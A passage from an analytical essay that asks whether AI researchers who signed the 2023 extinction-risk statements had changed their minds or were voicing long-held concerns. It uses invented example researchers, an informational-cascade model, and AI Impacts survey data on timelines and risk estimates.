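The main difficulty for the release explanation is that some of the best-known signatories had voiced this concern for years. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a stronger claim than the sentence he signed in 2023. In a second post he called for governments to regulate such systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also signed the May statement, had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

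Hendrycks's "coming-out" therefore can't describe Altman or Legg. Hendrycks said only that it applied to some industry leaders, and others may have kept quiet. But the chief executives are poor examples of people who broke their silence.

Many more signatories had signed earlier group statements. Whether these count as voicing the concern depends on what they said. Demis Hassabis, Legg, Russell and Eric Horvitz all signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on research priorities for AI. The letter recommends research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that society can enjoy the benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction. An attached document on research topics discusses the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, among many other topics such as unemployment and the law on self-driving cars.

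Yann LeCun, one of the field's most prominent sceptics about extinction risk from AI, also signed that letter in 2015. Signing it therefore did not require much worry, and a signature is almost no evidence of whether someone thought AI might kill everyone. A researcher who signed could have been hiding a serious fear of extinction or could have had no such fear.

The Asilomar principles are harder to interpret. The Institute drew up these 23 principles around a conference in California in January 2017, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them, including Hassabis and Russell. One principle is that "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Those who signed publicly accepted that extinction from AI was worth taking seriously, but they did not say it was likely. Someone who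 thought the expected impact was close to zero could sign in good conscience, because the principle would then require almost no effort.

These researchers had named the risk without saying how much it worried them. Signing the May statement went further, because someone who calls a risk a global priority alongside nuclear war can't think it negligible. An Asilomar signatory who signed in 2023 might have become more worried since 2017, or might have already held the stronger view then and found no statement that expressed it.

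*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper from 2016, shows how hard it is to tell whether researchers changed their minds or already held the concern. In it, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and four colleagues described practical ways in which AI systems might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as their running example. They wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Amodei and Steinhardt both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Perhaps they were already worried about extinction in 2016 and chose a tone that other researchers would take seriously, or perhaps they meant exactly what they wrote, which was sensible advice whatever they thought of the extreme scenarios.

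Asilomar also raises a problem for the threshold model. If researchers were only waiting for company, the more than a thousand colleagues who signed should have been enough to start the cascade in 2017. The best explanation is probably that few people noticed. A list of names can lower other people's thresholds only if they have seen it and know what the signatories meant. Existential risk appeared in the twenty-first of 23 principles, and hardly anyone outside the field read it. The May statement was 22 words long, and Hendrycks told Roose that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message.

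The release explanation therefore does not apply to those who had already said plainly that AI might destroy humanity. It may apply to those who had signed something milder, and to the much larger number who had said nothing in public. This order fits the model in one respect, since the most worried people have the lowest thresholds and should speak first. Most people who waited until 2023 were probably less worried than Russell or Altman had been, or had more to lose.

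### Whether a survey answer is a hidden conviction

One kind of evidence that researchers already held this concern predates ChatGPT and does not depend on their memories. Almost half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They answered privately, so they had little reason to worry about what colleagues would think.

Those who favour the updating explanation reply that an answer to an anonymous survey does not amount to a suppressed conviction. A researcher who has never thought about the question has to divide 100% among several outcomes, and putting 10% on the worst one may feel like ordinary caution. Nobody silenced this researcher, who had no wish to speak. If the same researcher signed a warning the next May, something had changed, even if their answer would still have been 10%.

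This is a good reply to the claim that half the field feared ridicule. The survey did not ask respondents whether they had wanted to speak, or what had stopped them. The reply is less damaging to the release explanation itself, which requires only that researchers would have given roughly the same answer in confidence before and after. The researcher who wrote 10% both times meets that requirement. The danger may have come to feel more real, as Joe Carlsmith reported of himself, or somebody may simply have asked for a signature.

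The reply also weakens the evidence that researchers changed their minds. If a number in a survey is too casual to show that someone was worried in 2022, a rise in the same number in 2023 is poor evidence that they became worried. A signature can be casual too, since agreeing to one sentence by email takes less effort than filling in the survey did. For a researcher whose friends and employer had already signed, it may have needed no more conviction.

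## Explanations that combine new belief and old concern

Clara's two histories differ in whether her belief was new or one she had long held and kept quiet. Asking her in confidence in early 2022 would have settled which was true, because she had a definite view about extinction and had formed it herself. Other people who signed in May 2023 may have had no such view, or may have given different answers depending on how someone asked.

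### An old fear with a new date

Ingrid, another invented researcher, has thought since graduate school that people would struggle to control machines smarter than they are. She thinks there is a 20% chance of human extinction if anyone builds such machines. Until 2022 she expected building them to take another century or more, and she left the problem to her successors. Because of GPT-4, she now thinks they could be built by 2040, and she signs.

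Ingrid fits the *changed-date explanation*, in which a signatory long believed that human-level AI would be dangerous but thought it remote, and changed only the expected date. Like Clara when only her timeline changed, she changed her mind without coming to think the machines themselves more dangerous, so her answer to a survey question about that danger alone would stay the same. She can also truthfully say that she always thought AI was dangerous, which makes her sound like a case of release. But she wasn't holding anything back. She saw no point in warning the public about something a century away, and friendlier colleagues would have made no difference.

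In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad ability. LeCun signed neither document. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, revising that estimate leads people to sign only if they also think such AI would be dangerous.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who criticised the May statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, thought that most signatories still expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need a major scientific advance. This was an opinion about other people's beliefs, but if they were right, few of the signatories were like Ingrid.

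### A worry kept from oneself

Rafael runs a large laboratory that trains language models. In 2019 he read the argument that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could escape human control. He found no flaw in it but never asked what it meant for his own work. When students brought it up, he changed the subject. In spring 2023 students and journalists ask him about it every week, so he finally spends a weekend thinking about it and then signs.

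The *avoidance explanation* is that a signatory knew the argument but avoided dwelling on it because it threatened their work and self-image. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he had been "looking the other way", although he also revised his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

Whatever Rafael hid from his colleagues, he also hid from himself. In *Living a Lie*, a study of preference falsification, Duffy and Lafky (2018) distinguish it from self-deception because people do it in public, to fit in. Rafael was protecting his opinion of his work, so he would have kept quiet in 2022 even among sympathetic colleagues. The updating explanation doesn't fit him well either, because he could have worked out in 2019 everything he learned in 2023.

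Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Even in a secret ballot, Rafael's answer would have depended on when and how he was asked. In 2022, he would have put the chance of extinction at 1% if a survey had reached him at the end of a long day, and at 10% if it had come with a free weekend and instructions to think.

It is hard to distinguish Rafael, who had a motive for looking away, from someone who was merely busy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least concerned were also least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Perhaps they would have worried more if they had read more, or perhaps they saw no reason to read about a danger they didn't believe in. Neither explanation requires a motive like Rafael's, and inattention without one was probably more common.

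### Learning from other people's signatures

Mei works on computer vision. She tries GPT-4 and finds it clever but shallow, and she thinks the arguments about extinction are too speculative to judge. Then Hinton leaves Google, and two colleagues she admires tell her they are worried. She reasons that they know more about this than she does, raises her estimate of the conditional risk, and signs.

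On the *learning-from-others explanation*, a signatory treated respected colleagues' concern as evidence. Mei's belief is new, so this is updating, not release. It is unusual updating because she learned about her colleagues, while her opinion of GPT-4 stayed the same. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, point out that this is not irrational, since people often know little about a risk and do well to take account of those who seem to know more.

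This becomes a problem when many people do it in turn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an *informational cascade* as a situation in which a person does best to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests. Mei is not in a cascade if a worse impression of GPT-4 would have stopped her from signing.

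In their simplest example, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not why. In the case of AI, suppose each researcher starts out thinking AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each then forms a private impression, which is right 75% of the time, and signs a warning if danger seems more likely than safety.

The first researcher simply follows their own impression. Suppose they sign. A second researcher who also has a worrying impression signs too, while one with a reassuring impression has one piece of evidence on each side and tosses a coin. If the second signs as well, the third is in a peculiar position. Two signatures in a row have a probability of 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.656 if AI is dangerous, and 0.25 × 0.625 ≈ 0.156 if it is safe. (The second signs 87.5% of the time in a dangerous world because of the coin.) Even if the third researcher's own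 impression is reassuring, their credence that AI is dangerous should be

(0.656 × 0.25) ÷ (0.656 × 0.25 + 0.156 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58.

So the third researcher signs either way. The fourth can learn nothing from the third's signature, faces the same choice, and signs too. Everyone afterwards does the same, so hundreds of signatures can depend on what the first two researchers thought.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, with impressions this accurate, a long line of people settles on the right answer about 81% of the time. That is barely better than one person deciding alone, but a vote among hundreds of people, each relying on their own impression, would almost never be wrong.

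Who signs first also matters. If Hinton signs first and his impressions are right 80% of the time, a second researcher with a reassuring impression should still think danger 57% likely, and sign. The whole list then depends on Hinton's impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues advise anyone who wants to change a community's behaviour to start with its best-informed member, and the Center for AI Safety did something similar when it showed Hinton its statement early.

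An informational cascade differs from the process Kuran described in his work on revolutions, where people already hold the opinion and wait for safety in numbers. In Kuran's process each new supporter makes the movement harder to reverse, but a cascade stays fragile however long it gets, because people who join later add no information. One piece of public evidence weaker than a single researcher's impression can make the next person think for themselves.

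Unlike the people in that line, AI researchers in 2023 could often see reasons as well as decisions, since Hinton explained his in interviews and GPT-4 was available to try. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that when people can see each other's evidence, it keeps accumulating and the group eventually gets the answer right. Timing also rules out some copying. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute collected signatures from hundreds of experts weeks before it published the March letter, so those people had no public list to follow, though they may have heard a few names.

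People in the model can also see who declined, but a list of signatories doesn't show refusals. Mei could read 350 names in May without knowing whether the Center had approached 400 people or 4,000. She should have allowed for the refusals she couldn't see and for the well-known researchers who disagreed. Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter essay *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the scientists who signed but still did not see the danger.

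It remains plausible that researchers learned from each other in a looser way, which need not have started with a published list. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran said that dinner-party conversation gives people clues about shifts in private opinion before anyone voices them in public. Researchers have similar conversations at conferences. Kuran and Sunstein add that purely informational cascades are rare because social pressure is almost always present. The names that persuaded Mei also made it safer for her to sign, and she may not know which effect mattered more.

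### Signing for another reason

Joseph studies computer security. He has always put the chance of extinction from AI at about one in a thousand. He worries about fraud and surveillance, and thinks governments should take AI as seriously as they take pandemics. When the May statement arrives by email, he takes it to mean roughly that and signs it.

The *other-reasons explanation* is that a signatory signed for reasons unrelated to extinction. Joseph has not become more worried about extinction and was not hiding an earlier worry about it. He believes the sentence as he understands it, so he isn't being cynical, as some critics suspected the executives of being. His concern about fraud may have been new in 2023 or merely easier to voice, but neither possibility would be evidence of a change in his views on extinction.

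The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, signed the May statement but wrote two days after its release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Schneier is a careful reader, yet he missed the main word in a 22-word sentence, so others may have read it just as loosely. Loose reading is even more plausible for the March letter, which listed several harms. Most of the early signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec did not foresee its apocalyptic scenario.

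### What changed in each case

The four researchers would have answered a confidential question about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 roughly as follows.

| Researcher | Early 2022 | May 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 2% | 16% | The date |
| Rafael | 1%, or 10% after a weekend's thought | 10% | Attention |
| Mei | 1% | 6% | Trust in others, which raised her conditional risk |
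| Joseph | 0.1% | 0.1% | Only the cost of speaking, once someone sent him a sentence to sign |

If all four had filled in a quick anonymous survey on both dates, three would have given a higher answer on the second. A reader could fairly conclude that most of the group had changed their minds, but not that all three had found something alarming in GPT-4, because only Ingrid had.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. In a single month, a researcher could come to expect advanced AI sooner after trying GPT-4, finally consider an argument they had avoided, and be encouraged by Hinton's example to speak publicly.

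Belief and speech can also change years apart. Duffy and Lafky studied this with a laboratory game in which players earn more when more of the group makes the same public choice, and three times as much again when the choice matches their own assigned opinion. Everyone starts with the old opinion, and one player per round switches to the new one. Duffy and Lafky predict that public statements will change in jumps even though opinions change at a steady rate. In a group of twelve, they expect the first three converts to keep stating the old opinion until there is a fourth, when all four will state the new one. Once there are ten converts, they expect the last two holdouts to start pretending to agree.

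When the reward for conforming was high enough, groups in the experiment occasionally kept expressing the old opinion even after most members had privately dropped it. An AI researcher who became worried in 2021 and spoke in 2023 would be a similar case. The release explanation covers this researcher because they would have given the same answer in early 2022, but new evidence had also changed their mind in 2021.

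### Whether a late conclusion from old evidence counts

Rafael raised his credence from 1% to 10% without learning anything new about AI. The definitions so far do not settle whether that is genuine updating.

The argument against calling this an update is that updating means responding to evidence, and Rafael already had all of his evidence in 2019. An ideal reasoner would have drawn the conclusion then, so in 2023 he was correcting a mistake. An outsider who has already studied the argument Rafael read, and given it due weight, should not become more worried because he now accepts it. If they treat his signature as a finding about GPT-4, they will count the old argument twice.

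But nobody is an ideal reasoner. A mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms learns something, even though the axioms already implied it. Rafael is in a similar position, and it would be odd to tell him that he had really believed in the danger since 2019, when he went on hiring people to build the thing he now fears. His signature can also inform outsiders who haven't studied the argument, because he had barely examined it in 2019 but by 2023 had done so and found it convincing, despite having strong reasons to want it to fail.

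Kuran's later work makes it harder to separate old evidence from new. His model of revolutions held private opinions fixed and let only public ones change. In *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993), he argued that when people misrepresent their beliefs, both public discussion and private knowledge get poorer. If people treat an idea as unthinkable, it can eventually stop occurring to anyone. He distinguished *hard beliefs*, which rest on a person's own observation and analysis, from *soft beliefs*, which people hold only because others seem to. He added that people tend not to think about questions their predecessors treated as settled.

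Many researchers' confidence that AI would not cause a catastrophe may have depended on what they believed their colleagues thought. A student who entered the field in 2015 and heard older colleagues laugh at the idea would reasonably have assumed that they had looked into it. If some of those colleagues were privately worried and others had never looked into it, the student had little basis for confidence. When the worried colleagues spoke up in 2023, the student learned that their earlier silence had not meant they were unconcerned. That was new evidence for the student, even though it was not about GPT-4, and it existed only because other people stopped hiding an old concern.

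Rafael is best described as having changed his mind without new evidence about AI. The change itself is what matters to a historian of the field, but an outsider deciding how much to worry should care more about the reason for it. In Rafael's case, the outsider can read the argument from 2019 instead of relying on his signature.

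## Did researchers come to expect advanced AI sooner?

In anonymous surveys, AI researchers as a group brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by more than a decade between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. An unpopular answer could do them little harm, so this is the best evidence that beliefs in the field changed, and not only what people were willing to say in public.

The surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They cover the whole field, not just the people who signed the March letter or the May statement. Grace and colleagues thank some respondents by name for taking part in 2023, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, but the published answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell which are theirs.

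### How the surveys worked

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. For the 2023 survey, it emailed people who had published in 2022 at either of those conferences, at three others or in a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%). Each respondent could claim $50, because a trial had shown that payment brought in more replies.

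Both surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents said when they expected *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when they expected *full automation of labour* (FAOL), meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility, whether or not anyone chooses to use the machines.

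Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until they thought the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL).

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's three numbers. Each curve shows how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged the curves for each future year to get the *aggregate forecast*. Its 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

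The aggregate date may not match what most researchers think. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so their aggregate date is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

### What the researchers expected

AI Impacts and its collaborators had run a similar survey in 2016, so Grace and colleagues could compare three sets of forecasts.

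| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, while AI learned to beat the best Go players and write passable prose. It then moved another 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

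The 50% date for FAOL fell much further, by 48 years, but it is less reliable. The 2022 figure came from only 202 people, and the 2016 figure from 97. The date had also risen by 26 years between 2016 and 2022 for no obvious reason, so some of the later fall may only have reversed a chance increase. Measured from 2016, the date fell by 22 years.

The 13-year shift also looks smaller when expressed as a probability. In a January 2023 review of AI forecasts, the research group Epoch AI listed the 2022 survey's estimate as a 40% chance of HLMI by 2050. The 2023 survey's estimate for the same year was slightly over 50%. If a researcher's forecast rose by that much and their conditional risk stayed at 0.1, their estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would have risen from 4% to a little over 5%. Few people would go from silence to signing a public warning because of that. But an average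 can hide large changes among a minority, and signatories may have come disproportionately from that minority.

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Forecasts for these tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 1.0 year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

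Part of the reason is that researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not come forward by 13 years. The date for HLMI also depends on the hardest tasks, not the average one. And respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers a quarter of a century earlier than respondents in 2022 did, which might lead someone to expect everything else sooner too.

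Probably few respondents arrived at a date for HLMI by thinking about which tasks AI would master last. In 2023 the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, while the date for HLMI was 24 years away. A machine that can do every task can do that one, so the HLMI date should not be the earlier of the two. The HLMI answers probably reflect a general impression of how fast AI is moving. A change in that impression is still a change of mind, but the exact figure of 13 years deserves little weight.

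### Why anonymous answers favour the updating explanation

Fear of ridicule can explain why someone kept quiet at a conference, but it is a poor explanation for their answers to an anonymous questionnaire. Under the release explanation, speaking openly became less risky but researchers' views stayed the same, so the two surveys should have produced about the same dates.

A defender of the release explanation could reply that people consider what is respectable to say even when they fill in a private form. Someone answering quickly may write whatever number sounds sensible. In 2022, "twenty years" may have sounded like a crank's answer, but by late 2023 famous scientists were saying it on television. The answers could then have changed without anyone thinking harder about AI.

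The task forecasts count against this reply, because they did not all move together. Grace and colleagues tested the change in forecasts for each of the 32 tasks, using the respondents who gave years instead of probabilities. At a conventional threshold, I would expect chance alone to make the change statistically significant for one or two tasks. It was significant for seven, all with earlier dates.

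Five of the seven involve language or speech: writing a bestseller, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, transcribing speech, and translating a new language from subtitled films. The dates for folding laundry, assembling Lego and proving publishable theorems hardly changed.

That is roughly what one would expect from people who had spent a year with ChatGPT and its rivals. A general change in which views sounded respectable would more likely have shifted the forecasts for every task. The other two tasks fit this pattern less well, since reconstructing a scene from video and running a 5-kilometre race with a robot body have little to do with chatbots.

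However, the surveys support only one part of the updating explanation. The expected dates for HLMI changed, but there was no matching change in how dangerous the typical researcher thought it would be. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years.

### Whether different people gave the answers

Both surveys were *repeated cross-sections*, meaning that each drew a new sample. The average answer can change even if no one changes their mind, because different people are answering.

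The most obvious difference between the surveys is that the 2023 one added four venues. In 2023, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from the others by about three months on HLMI and about six years on FAOL, far too little to account for the forecasts moving 13 and 48 years earlier.

A change in where respondents came from could not easily explain the fall either. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even replacing a sample that had none of them with one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation counts or years in the field.

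A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out. After ChatGPT, researchers who were excited about AI may have been more willing to take a 15-minute survey about its future. But the invitations described the topic only vaguely, and just 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. In both surveys, the median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. A more excitable group in 2023 would probably have given higher figures.

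Some AI researchers have accused the survey of a bias towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their concerns about how AI Impacts framed its questions and about its funding. Some of the money came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. These concerns are reasonable when judging the answers to a single survey, but they matter less for the change between surveys. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions both times, and a constant bias cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other.

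An earlier survey gives a better reason for caution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey whose overall date for HLMI did not differ significantly from the 2016 result. But the survey also included some of the people who had answered in 2016, and that group's aggregate date had moved from 2062 to 2076. So individuals' forecasts can change considerably while the field's average barely changes, and a group's date can move by 14 years without an event as conspicuous as ChatGPT's release.

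### How much depends on wording and arithmetic

The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the two groups presumably held much the same beliefs.

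The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL in 2023 are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One possible explanation is that the FAOL questions first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and so reminded people how much work is physical.

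In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the 2023 data. He treated HLMI and FAOL as the same question asked two ways and combined them, which gave a 50% date of 2073. He also took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This choice affected the results more than replacing the gamma curves with curves that matched every respondent's numbers exactly, which made very little difference. He was unsure whether the mean or the median was better.

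Adamczewski's date of 2073 is a useful corrective because people who cite the survey tend to quote only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. He looked at 20 works that cited the survey, and of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the one for HLMI. He also found that respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. He notes that some purists might conclude that expert opinion on the subject is "undefined or unstable".

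His reanalysis covers only 2023, so it does not measure how far the combined date had moved since 2022. Grace and colleagues tested for that kind of change among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. They used a *trimmed mean*, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest answers. The expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 17 years. So the fall does not depend on a few extreme answers or on averaging the curves.

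The respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years also seem to have come to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2023 they expected it in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022, even though asking about fixed years produces later dates in every survey.

These checks don't rule out the possibility that ChatGPT changed what people pictured when they read the HLMI question, even though its wording stayed the same. A respondent in 2022 might have thought of "every task" as including plumbing and surgery, while one in 2023 might have thought mainly of things people do at a keyboard. That could have brought the date forward even if respondents expected AI to master plumbing no sooner than before. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the date for FAOL also moved earlier, and those respondents had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

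### What the researchers were responding to

The second survey took place about five months after the May statement. By then, respondents had seen GPT-4, but they had also seen hundreds of colleagues sign warnings, and had probably heard that Hinton and Bengio now expected human-level AI sooner. Some may have changed their forecasts because they trusted people who seemed to know more, which is also why Mei, the invented computer-vision researcher, signed.

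That would make the survey weak evidence of why the first signatories signed, because the new forecasts would be partly a result of the signatures, not a reason for them.

The shift in language tasks suggests that the systems themselves had some influence, since neither statement covered when AI would write a bestseller. Respondents' reports about their own work are evidence against this. The share who said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Most researchers do not build large language models, and many of them may have learned about the new systems much as the public did, by trying them and reading the news.

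The surveys cannot show when in those months the change happened. For that, the best available evidence comes from forecasts that people revise continually.

### Forecasts that moved before ChatGPT

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and change their forecast at any time. One question on the site is when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the community's forecast in mid-2023 as January 2026. About a year earlier, it was October 2042.

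Those two dates are nearly 17 years apart, and a good part of the drop probably came before ChatGPT. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) announced Gato, a single system that could chat, caption images and play video games. One forecaster, who had predicted 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, moved to 2026 because of that news alone. The community forecast had also reached 2026 by mid-2023.

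But this forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, and Gato showed that someone would. That had little to do with AI becoming more capable in general, so part of the fall reflects the question's unusual requirements. The forecast had also been erratic for years, moving from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021.

Professional forecasters also gave early dates for advanced AI before GPT-4 was released. In January, Samotsvety (2023) published its members' forecasts for AI that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. One member gave a 50% chance by 2034 and another by 2039.

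AI researchers appear to have changed their expectations later than these forecasters did. The 2022 survey opened a month after Gato's announcement, yet its date for HLMI was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the timing suggests that most of the field had not yet reacted to the advances of early 2022. If so, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have mattered less as new evidence than because they led busy researchers to notice how much AI had already improved.

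### Forecasts since 2023

Forecasters have since moved some of their dates even earlier. Metaculus has a second, harder question about when the first "general" AI system will arrive. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the median was November 2030.

The forecast for weakly general AI, by contrast, moved later. January 2026 passed without an announcement that met the conditions, and by July 2026 the community expected one in September 2027. On that question, the forecasters of 2023 overreacted, or at least underestimated how long a system would take to meet every condition.

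Expert opinion since 2023 is harder to compare with the earlier surveys. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on how AI would progress by 2030. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticizes how the institute presented this result. The panel had predicted which of three scenarios future experts would consider the best match for 2030, so even progress far slower than the slow scenario would have counted toward it. The institute then changed the wording of its report.

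A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* added that the scenario the panel used as a baseline was already more optimistic about AI's abilities than Metaculus or an earlier expert survey. If that is right, the options may have led respondents to predict faster progress. Either way, the 28% cannot be converted into a date for HLMI, and it is weak evidence about whether researchers' timelines kept getting shorter.

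### Whether the 2023 revision was too small

Researchers' earlier forecasts were too late for some tasks and too early for others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. Researchers had expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They had also expected it to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but it still could not at the time of the comparison.

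Mathematics gives a clearer test of the 2023 survey. Respondents put a 50% chance on AI being able to solve a long-standing open problem without further human help within 27 years, by 2050. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

Less than three years later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

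For mathematics, then, the 2023 revision was much too small, and the excitement of that year did not make researchers too optimistic. The 2022 survey did not include the question about open problems, but both surveys asked when AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait was almost identical in the two surveys.

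A forecast of 2047 for HLMI may not be too late, because the definition covers every task, including physical ones, and a machine that can settle an 80-year-old conjecture may still be unable to wire a house. But respondents in 2023 expected open mathematical problems to be among the last things AI would solve, even later than HLMI, so their forecasts for other intellectual work were probably too cautious as well.

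## Did researchers come to think advanced AI more dangerous?

On average, AI researchers thought human-level AI about as likely to end in disaster as they had before, although they had come to expect it sooner.

### The estimates before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts asked about danger in two ways. It told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, then asked them to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. It also asked randomly chosen groups about extinction itself. One version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Another asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues compared the answers from the two years.

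| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

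On the HLMI question, respondents in 2023 were less worried. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop. But researchers probably feared extinction almost as much as before, since the answers about extinction held steady. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale.

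Support for safety research hardly changed either. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give it higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. According to AI Impacts, a third in both years thought it should get "much more" priority, over twice the share in 2016, so most of the growth in strong support came before ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016.

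### How large a change the surveys could have missed

Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so the observed rise of 0.5 percentage points is compatible with a real change anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. For the version about losing control, which 162 people answered in 2022, the range is from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 3. If the true change was the same on both versions, the two results together make a rise of more than 3 points unlikely. The field's average estimate therefore did not double, but it could have risen from 16% to 18%, a change too small for these surveys to detect.

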